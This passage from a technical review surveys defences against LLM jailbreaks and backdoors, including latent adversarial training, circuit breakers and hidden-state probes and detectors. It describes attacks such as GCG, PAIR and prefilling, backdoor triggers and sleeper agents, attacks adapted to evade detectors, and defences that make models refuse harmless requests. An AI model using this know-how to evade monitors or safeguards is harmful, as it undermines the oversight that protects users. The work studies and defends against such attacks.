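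Every model on the frontiers came from LAT. LAT improved the area under the frontier by 68 per cent more than input-level training did for both the 18 attacks and the patch backdoors, but by only 1.5 per cent more for the natural-feature backdoors. Input-level training, which protects models against small pixel changes, made most of them more vulnerable to the 18 attacks.

### Results on text

For text classification, Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large to recognise descriptions of people being injured. The model had eight backdoors, each a single mislabelled sentence that appeared 250 times in the training data. One described a robot doctor healing a patient but was labelled as an injury. LAT perturbed layer 3 of 24, and the test attacks were misleading passages written by people.

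Here LAT's improvement in area was only 1.1 per cent greater for the attacks and 1.0 per cent greater for the backdoors. It did best among models that balanced robustness with ordinary accuracy, but not at the extremes. The gain may have been smaller because the input-level baseline perturbed embeddings, since words have no gradient. The text experiment so compared perturbations only a few layers apart, while the image experiment compared perturbing pixels with perturbing a late hidden state. LAT also had the benefit of a search over layers, which the baseline did not need or get.

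Casper and colleagues tested text generation with Llama-2-7B-chat and two datasets of good and bad responses, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and BeaverTails. They trained the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and planted eight backdoors, each linking a keyword to a nonsensical sentence. They then trained it on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing its internal state at layer 4 of 32, to see how much of the undesirable text and the backdoors it would forget.

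On BeaverTails, LAT was better than embedding-level training at making the model forget undesirable text. On Anthropic's data the methods performed about equally well, probably because the good and bad responses were so similar. LAT removed backdoors better on Anthropic's data, but embedding-level training removed them better on BeaverTails, even though the backdoors were the same in both experiments. Backdoor removal on BeaverTails was the only case in which input-side training broadly did better than LAT.

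With some settings and stopping times, training on clean data left a backdoor more firmly embedded than before. This happened with LAT, embedding-level training and random perturbations. The clean data contained no triggers, so the training did not directly penalise the backdoor responses. Casper and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues found something similar in 2024, when adversarial training strengthened a backdoor they had deliberately planted in a model, which they called a "sleeper agent".

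These text-generation tests measured the model's loss on the unwanted text, which shows how improbable the text had become but not how often the model would produce it. They included no jailbreaks. When LAT was first applied to language models of this size, the evidence for it was therefore strong on images and mixed on text.

### Choosing the layer and the bound

Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable than input-level training and harder to configure. In DeBERTa, most early layers gave good results, and layer 3 gave the best. This doesn't fit well with the argument for LAT, since concepts should become more abstract in later layers. However, an early perturbation passes through more of the network, so training on it may correct more of the model's computation.

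The bound is even harder to choose, because a distance in a hidden state has no clear meaning and neurons vary greatly in their usual range. Casper and colleagues tried scaling the perturbation by each neuron's standard deviation, but found no clear difference. Developers usually try several bounds and keep the one that works, so the result may depend on which attacks they test.

### Perturbing embeddings towards a harmful answer

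A less ambitious approach still perturbs the embeddings, but for a different purpose. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) wanted a version of R2D2 that needed less computation. R2D2 trains a model on adversarial text found by GCG, an automated search for tokens that make a model comply when added to a prompt. Each search takes thousands of model evaluations.

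In continuous adversarial training, every token's embedding can move by up to ε in any direction. FreeLB, the method that Abouzaid and colleagues used as a baseline, also perturbs embeddings, but the perturbation here has a specific aim. For a harmful request *x*, it makes a particular harmful answer, *ŷ*, as likely as possible. The training loop then minimises

$$-\log p(y \mid x+\delta) + \log p(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) - \log p(y_u \mid x_u)$$

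where *y* is a refusal. The first two terms move the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer. The last term trains it on ordinary conversations, (*x*<sub>u</sub>, *y*<sub>u</sub>), with no perturbation. Without this term, a model can reduce the loss by refusing everything. A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary conversations and compares the model's probabilities with those of the original model, which limits how far it can drift.

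Finding a perturbation took ten forward and ten backward passes through the model, compared with 2,565 forward and five backward passes for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much computation over a whole training run. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also attributes the method's efficiency to using gradient descent on embeddings instead of a computationally intensive search for jailbreak prompts.

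The perturbed embeddings do not correspond to real tokens, so it was uncertain whether training on them would protect against text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that it usually did. PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded against Zephyr-7B 10 per cent of the time after continuous training and 40 per cent after R2D2. After training with CAPO, the small model Phi-3-mini resisted every attempt by GCG, PAIR and a third attack. The gain in robustness came from the perturbations, since fine-tuning without them produced none.

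These tests used only 40 harmful requests, and PAIR still often succeeded against Mistral-7B and one version of Phi-3-mini. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Those figures correspond to a sample of just four models, all variants of Gemma.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model with a good robustness score could still refuse harmless requests. The harmful requests in the training data were mostly commands, and the R2D2 model had learned to refuse commands of that form, including "Tell me a story". Standard ability tests did not reveal this because they left out the formatting that marks a user's message, and the model refused much less often without it. On 40 harmless commands, the models from continuous training refused far fewer than the R2D2 model.

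### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, took the harmful target into the hidden layers. Casper and colleagues' LAT is untargeted, meaning that the perturbation only pushes the model away from the right answer. In targeted LAT, it pushes the model towards a chosen harmful answer, *r*, and away from a refusal, *c*:

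$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r \mid f(x)+\delta) - \log\big(1 - P(c \mid f(x)+\delta)\big)$$

The model's own loss swaps *r* and *c* and adds a term to preserve its ordinary behaviour. For Llama 2, this term trained the model on normal conversations. For Llama 3, it penalised the KL divergence between the original and trained models' outputs on normal conversations, which generally worked better. The perturbation is applied only at the prompt's tokens, because the attack and the defence train towards different answers.

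Perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one. Sheshadri and colleagues chose four layers, spaced evenly through the network, and set a separate bound on the perturbation at each. They also had to mix in ordinary fine-tuning to keep training stable. The details of the loss seem to matter too. Their loss penalises harmful answers through log(1 − *P*), a form that Xhonneux and colleagues had tried when perturbing the embeddings, without getting a model that was both robust and useful.

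On Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues compared refusal training alone with refusal training plus embedding perturbations and targeted LAT. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. The figures are percentages.

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Combination with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| PAIR success | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
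| Prefilling success | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| General knowledge score (MMLU) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The combination was the most robust, but it scored 2.6 points lower on the knowledge test than refusal training. The Llama 3 results don't show how much of the gain in robustness came from targeted LAT, because they include no model trained with embedding perturbations but without LAT. The Llama 2 results do include such a model. Embedding perturbations and refusal training together cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7 to 3.0 per cent and GCG's from 16.8 to 1.9 per cent. That left little room for improvement, though adding LAT still gave the best average robustness.

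These figures also depend on the grader, the model that judges whether each answer was harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues tried two. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 8.9 per cent under one and 54.0 per cent under the other. The defences ranked similarly under both, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their most robust Llama 3 models by hand.

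On the same task, untargeted LAT did less damage to general performance than targeted LAT. It was about as robust or slightly less robust against most attacks, and much less robust against GCG and prefilling. Knowing the harmful answer in advance therefore helps, which weakens the original claim that LAT needs no knowledge of the failure.

The backdoor results are the strongest in the paper. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had backdoored to give harmful answers after a secret trigger phrase. They retrained each with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, both with and without LAT. The training used ordinary prompts and a separate set of harmful text. DPO alone did little. For one model, the harmlessness score with the trigger present was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after DPO and 2.7 after DPO with LAT.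 Without the trigger, scores were between about 3 and 4.4 after either method. LAT improved all five models, though the weakest result, at 0.0, suggests that part of that backdoor survived.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest LAT as a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. A developer can use their method without knowing the trigger, but needs a rough idea of what the backdoor makes the model do, because the harmful text supplies the target. A developer who suspects a backdoor in a downloaded model may not know this.

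Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether LAT removes an ability or only makes it harder to reach. They used several methods to make models forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then repeatedly retrained each model on the same two examples of the forgotten material. Retraining recovered 74.7 per cent of the lost performance in models that had been made to forget without LAT, and 59.9 per cent in those where LAT was used, so most of the knowledge was evidently still there in both cases. They conclude that their results support, but do not confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour.

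### Removing the refusal feature during training

Searching for a perturbation takes time and requires a bound. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) avoid both the search and the bound by calculating the perturbation from data. They build on a finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in the hidden states. They estimate this direction, known as the refusal feature, by subtracting the average last-token hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones.

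Their method, ReFAT, replaces the part of a harmful request's hidden state that lies along this direction:

$$h' = h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h + \bar{r}$$

Here *r̂* is the direction scaled to length 1, and *r̄* is the average component of harmless prompts along it. If harmless prompts average 1 along the direction, a harmful request that measures 7 would be reset to 1, and the rest of its hidden state would stay the same. The model is then trained to refuse the request anyway, so it has to find other evidence of harm. ReFAT recalculates the direction from new samples during training because the model's hidden states keep changing.

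This answers the objection about unreachable states well, because Yu and colleagues have evidence that real attacks cause a similar change. They measured how four kinds of jailbreak shifted the hidden states of harmful requests. In all but the earliest layers, the average shift pointed roughly opposite to the refusal feature. When they reset the feature to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. The developer also takes the size of the change from the data, and so doesn't have to guess a bound. However, the evidence comes from attacks on models without this defence. A successful attack on a model that no longer relies on the refusal feature may have to work in another way.

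In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that ReFAT should not treat every dimension of the hidden state alike. Their method, LATPC, pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones and calculates the difference between the hidden states in each pair. It selects the dimensions where this difference varies least across pairs, which the researchers assume signal harm most reliably, and removes the average difference only from those dimensions. Robustness improved as the method selected more dimensions, up to about 80 per cent, and then began to fall.

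LATPC also acts while the model is in use. When a linear classifier flags a hidden state as coming from a request that sounds harmful but is not, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, LATPC shifts that state just far enough towards the harmless side to change the classifier's output. This is meant to undo some of the excess caution that adversarial training causes.

### Circuit breakers

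Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) use no perturbations in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. A jailbreak can take any form, but it succeeds only if the model produces a harmful answer. Zou and colleagues argue that the hidden states behind such an answer do not depend on the attack that led to it. If training makes those states unusable, the developer needs examples of harmful answers but not of the prompts that might elicit them.

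Their method, representation rerouting, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. On harmful text *x*<sub>s</sub> and ordinary text *x*<sub>r</sub>, the losses are

$$L_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{orig}}(x_s),\, h_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big), \qquad L_r = \|h_{\text{orig}}(x_r) - h_{\text{new}}(x_r)\|_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original hidden state is (3, 4), a new state of (3, 4) gives a loss of 1, while (4, −3) gives 0. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so moving past a right angle doesn't reduce the loss further. The second loss keeps the hidden states for ordinary text where they were. Training begins with all the weight on *L*<sub>s</sub> and gradually shifts weight to the other loss until the two count equally.

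If the model already refuses harmful requests, including a request in the training text would produce the hidden states of a refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore remove the requests and train on the harmful answers alone. They also add examples of proper refusals to the ordinary text so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests.

Averaged over tests without an attack and under nine kinds of attack, the rate of harmful answers from Mistral-7B was 76.7 per cent for the original model, 31.7 per cent for an R2D2 model and 9.8 per cent with circuit breakers. On Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers reduced the rate from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent. Scores on a test of conversation fell only slightly with circuit breakers, from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama. R2D2 did better against GCG, the attack it trains on, with a rate of 7.8 per cent compared with 11.2 for circuit breakers.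 Against PAIR, which it does not train on, its rate was 59.9 per cent, compared with 23.3 for circuit breakers. This is what one would expect if training on particular attacks generalises poorly.

The claim that harmful states are independent of the attack is probably too strong. Attention lets every token in an answer draw on the prompt, so the same harmful sentence can produce different hidden states after different prompts. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found that the original tests had overestimated how robust circuit breakers are to attacks on embeddings.

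### Robustness and over-refusal side by side

Yi and colleagues compared several of these defences on Llama-3-8B, using the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. They measured over-refusal with 130 harmless requests that sound harmful. "Template search" in the table is an attack that refines a prompt template by random search. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Defence | GCG success | PAIR success | Template search success | Over-refusal |
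|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 62.4 | 91.8 | 10.0 |
| Untargeted LAT | 2.5 | 39.0 | 85.5 | 37.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 0.0 | 11.3 | 12.9 | 44.6 |
| ReFAT | 0.0 | 23.9 | 88.1 | 29.2 |
| LATPC | 0.6 | 17.0 | 13.8 | 26.2 |

All four defences nearly eliminated GCG's success but made the model refuse far more harmless requests. Targeted LAT was the most robust to PAIR and template search, but the model trained with it refused almost half of the borderline requests. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their Llama 3 model answered 99.8 per cent of harmless requests, but they used an easier set of requests and counted refusals by searching for set phrases. Yi and colleagues used a language model that also caught indirect refusals.

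Circuit breakers had an over-refusal rate of 13.3 per cent, the lowest of any defence in the comparison. Yi and colleagues gave no attack results for them because the model often answered jailbreaks with repeated or meaningless text. Zou and colleagues consider such output acceptable, since the aim is to stop the harmful answer. It would be more of a problem for a user whose innocent question set off the circuit breaker.

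LATPC wrongly refused about four fewer requests out of 130 than ReFAT. This difference is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives LATPC's over-refusal rate as 36.2 per cent. LATPC's resistance to template search also owes less to adversarial training than the comparison suggests, since the attack succeeded 67.9 per cent of the time without the calibration step. It is odd that a step meant to reduce refusals stopped so many attacks. On Mistral-7B, however, it raised the attack's success rate from 10.7 to 26.4 per cent.

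The gains against template search were much smaller on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Template search succeeded against the same trained models 67.0 per cent of the time with targeted LAT and 63.0 per cent with LATPC, compared with 76.0 per cent for the undefended model. A developer who had tested only on HarmBench would have thought that the defences nearly solved template search. The defences still helped on AdvBench overall, where the average success rate across all conditions was 15.5 per cent with LATPC, 16.8 per cent with targeted LAT and 34.9 per cent with no defence.

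Yi and colleagues looked at the hidden states to find out why the models became so cautious. Before adversarial training, requests that only sounded harmful were grouped with the harmless ones. Afterwards, they lay between the harmless and the harmful requests. Training had widened the region in which the models refused, and some legitimate questions now fell inside it.

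## The case for detecting attacks in internal representations

A developer can avoid the excess caution that comes with adversarial training by leaving the weights unchanged and using a detector that only reads the hidden states. If the detector lets a request through, the model answers exactly as it would have without the detector. Reading the hidden states takes little extra compute because the model produces them anyway, and the developer can replace the detector or move its threshold without retraining the model. But the detector offers no protection if someone downloads the weights and runs the model without it.

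Some detectors measure how far an input's hidden state lies from the hidden states of ordinary inputs, so they require no examples of attacks. Others learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.

### Distance from familiar examples

A nearest-neighbour detector checks whether a network's prediction agrees with the labels of the most similar training examples. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Latent Defence*, built one for image classifiers. Small encoder networks compress the hidden states of early layers to 10 dimensions for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or 100 for photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The encoders' training pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. When the network assigns a new image *x* to class *j*, each encoder finds the ten closest training images and counts those with a different label:

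$$\beta(x, j) = \big|\{\, i \in \Omega(x) : i \neq j \,\}\big|$$

Ω(*x*) is the list of the ten neighbours' labels. If the network classifies an image as a 3 but eight of its neighbours are 8s and two are 3s, the score is 8. The detector adds up the encoders' scores and flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold, which Zizzo and colleagues set using 750 ordinary images.

They also trained the network adversarially, so the detector's contribution is clearest on the images that still fooled the network. On SVHN, their figures imply that the detector caught about 74 per cent of these images when the attacker used projected gradient descent and ignored the detector, and about 32 per cent when the attacker knew about it. On MNIST, the share fell from 72 to 40 per cent. Because a count of neighbours has no gradient to follow, the attacker who knew about the detector instead moved each image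 towards the centre of the wrong class in the encoders' space. The detector also flagged 10 per cent of ordinary SVHN images and 2 per cent of ordinary MNIST images.

Encoders on deeper layers added little. Zizzo and colleagues attribute this to misclassified images looking more and more like the wrong class as they pass through the network.

Ordinary distance takes no account of the shape of the data. Hidden states usually vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others, so a short step in a direction where they hardly vary can be more suspicious than a long step elsewhere. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

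$$M(h) = \min_c \sqrt{(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu_c)}$$

where *h* is the new hidden state, μ<sub>c</sub> is the average hidden state for class *c*, and the covariance matrix Σ records how widely the data spread in each direction and which dimensions vary together.

Take a class whose hidden states have two dimensions, an average of (0, 0) and the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

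The data form a narrow ellipse along the rising diagonal, with a standard deviation of 3 along it and 1 across it. Point A, at (4, 4), is 5.7 from the centre in a straight line, and point B, at (2, −2), is 2.8 from it. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.9 and 2.8. If the data are normally distributed, 95 per cent of points in this class have a Mahalanobis distance below 2.45, so a detector with that cut-off passes A and flags B. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of 2.2 across the class, so neither of B's values is unusual by itself. Their combination is unusual because the two coordinates usually rise and fall together.

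This method assumes that each class forms one ellipse. A kernel density estimate drops that assumption and adds up a new input's similarity to every training example. Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, define the density and an outlier score as

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa\big[g(x),\, g(x_n)\big], \qquad T(x) = \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

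where *g* gives the hidden state and κ is a similarity that shrinks with distance. They call an input an outlier if its density is lower than that of any training example.

Sun and colleagues, who were studying unreliable predictions, not attacks, give three reasons to distrust a prediction. The input may be unlike anything in the training data, close to correctly classified examples of another class, or close to examples that the model got wrong in validation. An honest user can submit any of these. A detector that looks for unusual hidden states will therefore flag honest users with unusual inputs as well as attackers, and a developer can't separate the two by measuring distance more accurately.

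### Spectral signatures of poisoned data

A developer who suspects a backdoor can search the training set itself. Poisoned examples in a class have the same label as the clean ones but got it for a different reason, which is the trigger, so their hidden states may form a separate group. The method of spectral signatures looks for that group without knowing the trigger. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, collects the hidden states *h*<sub>i</sub> of all the examples in a class, subtracts their average *h̄*, and finds the direction *v* in which they vary most. Each example then gets the score

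$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

The developer deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains again.

For example, a class might contain 1,000 images, 50 of them poisoned, with each group having a variance of 1 in every direction and the groups' averages 6 units apart. Along the line between the groups, the variance of the whole class is 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6², or 2.7, so *v* points along that line. Poisoned images then score about 33 on average and clean ones about 1.1. If the averages are only 1 unit apart, the poison adds less than 0.05 to the variance. In real data some other direction will almost certainly vary more than that, and the scores will then be unrelated to the poison. The method therefore depends on a wide gap between the groups, which training tends to narrow, as Granziol's measurements of feature collapse showed.

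### A linear trace in text

Detectors designed for images do not carry over well to text, according to *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* (2022), which proposes a simpler one. A good text classifier packs the information it needs into a few directions of its final hidden state. To change the prediction, an attack has to change the values in those directions. It is also likely to disturb other directions that the classifier hardly uses, and this disturbance is the residue. The detector is a linear classifier,

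$$P(\text{attack} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where σ is the logistic function. With 768 dimensions there are 769 numbers to learn, and they come from training on ordinary texts and attacked copies of them.

The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that were attacks with the share of attacks that were flagged. Flagging every text scores 0.67 when the test set has equal numbers of ordinary and attacked texts. Across five tasks, the residue detector scored 0.80 to 0.99, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.75 to 0.78, and perplexity scored 0.67 to 0.69, little better than flagging everything. On one task, sorting encyclopaedia entries, the residue detector scored 0.80, lower than the 0.90 for a measure of the model's uncertainty.

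Attackers who knew about the detector did much less damage. The share of correct predictions they could overturn fell from 70 to 19 per cent on film reviews, and from 52–77 per cent to 14–23 per cent on three other tasks. But the test was not very demanding, because the attacker rejected any word that set off the detector and did not search for combinations of words that would avoid it.

The residue seems to come from the large jump a word's embedding makes when an attack replaces the word. In a further experiment, the attack instead moved the embeddings by small continuous amounts, which no real user can do. The residue detector then scored 0.67, the same as flagging everything, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.85 on the larger of these attacks.

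### Probes on live traffic

The residue detector is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. In January 2026, two laboratories published accounts of probes built for their commercial models. Probes are attractive because they need little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model of 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, 21,000 times as many.

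*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), from Anthropic, uses a probe to watch for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm for the shared opening.

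Cunningham and colleagues change the training in two ways. They average the probe's raw scores over the latest *M* = 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger a refusal:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\big(w \cdot h_{t-k} + b\big)$$

They also weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently rates the text there:

$$L = \sum_t a_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar{z}_{s}/\tau}}$$

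Here *y* is the label for the exchange, ℓ is the usual classification loss, and τ, set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. With only two positions, scoring −2 and 3, the weights are 0.007 and 0.993. The probe can therefore rate the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight and produces a large loss.

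A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 missed roughly 1.4 per cent of successful attacks in a set of about 7,000 previously collected jailbreak attempts. This was nearly as good as a classifier made from a separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two made fairly different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent to the Haiku classifier. The system then judges those exchanges by a weighted average of the two scores.

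Anthropic paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks. The table shows how many high-risk jailbreaks they found. A jailbreak was high-risk if a single strategy produced answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Cost relative to the previous system (%) | Live traffic refused (%) | High-risk jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
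| Previous system (separate input and output classifiers) | 100 | 0.073 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 | 1 in 198,000 |

The system with the probe clearly uses less compute, although it refused slightly more traffic than the two systems before it. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, and there would have been about a 12 per cent chance of seeing one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some rounds. The testers attacked the probe and the classifier together, so the result doesn't show how well the probe alone would withstand people trying to beat it.

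In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks using probes that read the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt. Probes that worked on short prompts failed on long ones. The simplest probe averages its score over all the tokens, so a long prompt dilutes a short request. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and every other token scores −1, the average is 2 for a 200-token prompt but −0.999 for a 900,000-token prompt.

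Taking the highest score instead of the average fixes the dilution. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe passes each hidden state through a small network to get a vector *y*<sub>j</sub>, scores it with several learned vectors *v*<sub>k</sub>, and adds up the maxima:

$$f = \sum_{k} \max_{j}\,(v_k \cdot y_j)$$

In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, however, some harmless token is quite likely to score highly. The design chosen for further tests is a compromise. It takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and uses the highest average. All figures in the table are percentages. Gemini 2.5 Flash here refers to a separate copy of the model that reads and judges the prompt.

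| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| Highest ten-token average | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

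The ten-token probe largely solved the problem of long prompts without the 22-fold increase in training cost that came from training on them. It flagged only 6.7 per cent of legitimate questions about security, half the rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it missed more than 40 per cent of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

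They write that one of their probes outperforms every language model they tried, but their main results table shows lower overall error for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The stronger case is again for using the probe as a first filter. Using it for clear cases and Flash for doubtful ones gave a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. Google has since put probes of this kind into production.

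### Following a prompt through the layers

A probe usually combines the layers it reads in one fixed formula, and many published detectors read only one layer or a few. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, argue that an attacker can therefore hide the signs of an attack where the detector doesn't measure them. Their method, MTK, follows a prompt through every layer and records which known prompts it resembles at each one.

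MTK needs a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts but no jailbreaks. A quarter of the harmless ones are borderline requests that merely sound dangerous. For a new prompt, MTK takes the hidden state of the last token at layer ℓ and sorts all 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from it. If π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*i*) is the position of reference prompt *i* in that order and *B* is the set of harmless prompts, the basic score at the layer is the position of the nearest harmless one:

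$$r_\ell = \min_{i \in B} \pi_\ell(i), \qquad \mathbf{r} = (r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_L)$$

In practice, MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts, which makes it less sensitive to a single stray example. If the ten closest references are all harmless, they rank 1 to 10 and the score is 5.5. If ten malicious prompts are closer, the harmless ones rank 11 to 20 and the score is 15.5. The score depends only on the order of the distances, so doubling every distance at a layer would not change it.

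The list **r**, with one score per layer, is the prompt's trajectory. An ordinary prompt stays close to harmless references at every layer, so its scores stay low. A jailbreak usually contains a malicious request inside text designed to get the model to comply. Zhang and colleagues found that such prompts tend to lie closer to malicious references around layers 16 to 20 and to move closer to harmless ones after about layer 22, sometimes switching back and forth.

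An isolation forest trained only on harmless trajectories turns the trajectory into a single anomaly score. This standard algorithm repeatedly splits data at random values and gives a high score to points that it separates from the rest in few splits. To allow a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, MTK sets the threshold at the score that 5 per cent of harmless prompts exceed.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten kinds of jailbreak on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. MTK averaged 0.94 and beat seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of attack and model. It wrongly flagged 2 per cent of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 55 per cent for SelfDefend, a detector that uses a second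 language model as the judge.

These figures may slightly overstate the method's performance. The reference bank and the test prompts both draw on AdvBench for malicious requests and on OR-Bench for borderline ones, according to Zhang and colleagues' own lists, although they write that the two come from different datasets. When they built the bank from other combinations of sources, the average fell to 0.88.

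The tests of MTK with informed attackers are more thorough than most. The attacker has the model's weights, knows the detector, and adapts the GCG search to seek both a successful jailbreak and a low detection score. Against four earlier detectors that read hidden states or gradients, the adapted attack succeeded undetected an average of 60 per cent of the time on Llama 2 and 88 per cent on Vicuna. Against MTK, it did so 17 per cent of the time on Llama 2 and 13 per cent on Vicuna.

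MTK's scores depend on positions in a sorted list, which have no gradient, so attackers can't optimise against the scores directly. Zhang and colleagues tried three substitutes based on distances to the reference prompts, each with nine different weights on evasion. Across the 27 runs, the highest share of attacks that succeeded undetected was 19 per cent. In one run with a heavy weight on evasion, MTK caught only 29 per cent of the attacks, but only 21 per cent of the attacks worked as jailbreaks.

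That pattern would help the defender if it proved reliable, since it suggests that a prompt has to stop working to look harmless. But the evidence comes from one search method and three stand-ins for the real objective. Deep Latent Defence also lacked a gradient, and a stand-in objective still cut the share of attacks it caught on SVHN by more than half. A smaller problem is that Zhang and colleagues calculate the rate of undetected success by multiplying the jailbreak success rate by the share of attacks missed, which is correct only if successful attacks are as easy to detect as failed ones. In the run where 72 per cent of attacks worked and MTK missed 24 per cent, the product is 17 per cent, but the true figure could be as high as 24.

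The false-alarm rate is a greater obstacle to using MTK by itself. It caught 93 per cent of ordinary GCG attacks when allowed to flag 5 per cent of harmless prompts, 74 per cent when allowed 1 per cent, and 19 per cent when allowed 0.1 per cent. The two other detectors in the test did even worse at 0.1 per cent. Anthropic's system refuses only 0.05 per cent of live traffic, a lower rate than any of these.

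### Must harmful behaviour leave a trace?

All these detectors rely on latent separability, the assumption that attacked and ordinary inputs occupy distinguishable regions of representation space. The argument for this assumption is that a model can't answer a request, however disguised, without representing what is being requested. Some results are consistent with this. The residue detector was trained on attacks that swapped words for synonyms, yet it scored 0.81 on attacks that added words at the end, close to its usual 0.84 on that task. Anthropic's probe did well on jailbreaks from testers whose work was not in its training data.

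The final hidden state determines the model's next-token probabilities, so an attack that changes those probabilities must also change that state. But a detector can only catch the attack reliably if the change is recognisable, consistent across attacks, and present in the representations it monitors.

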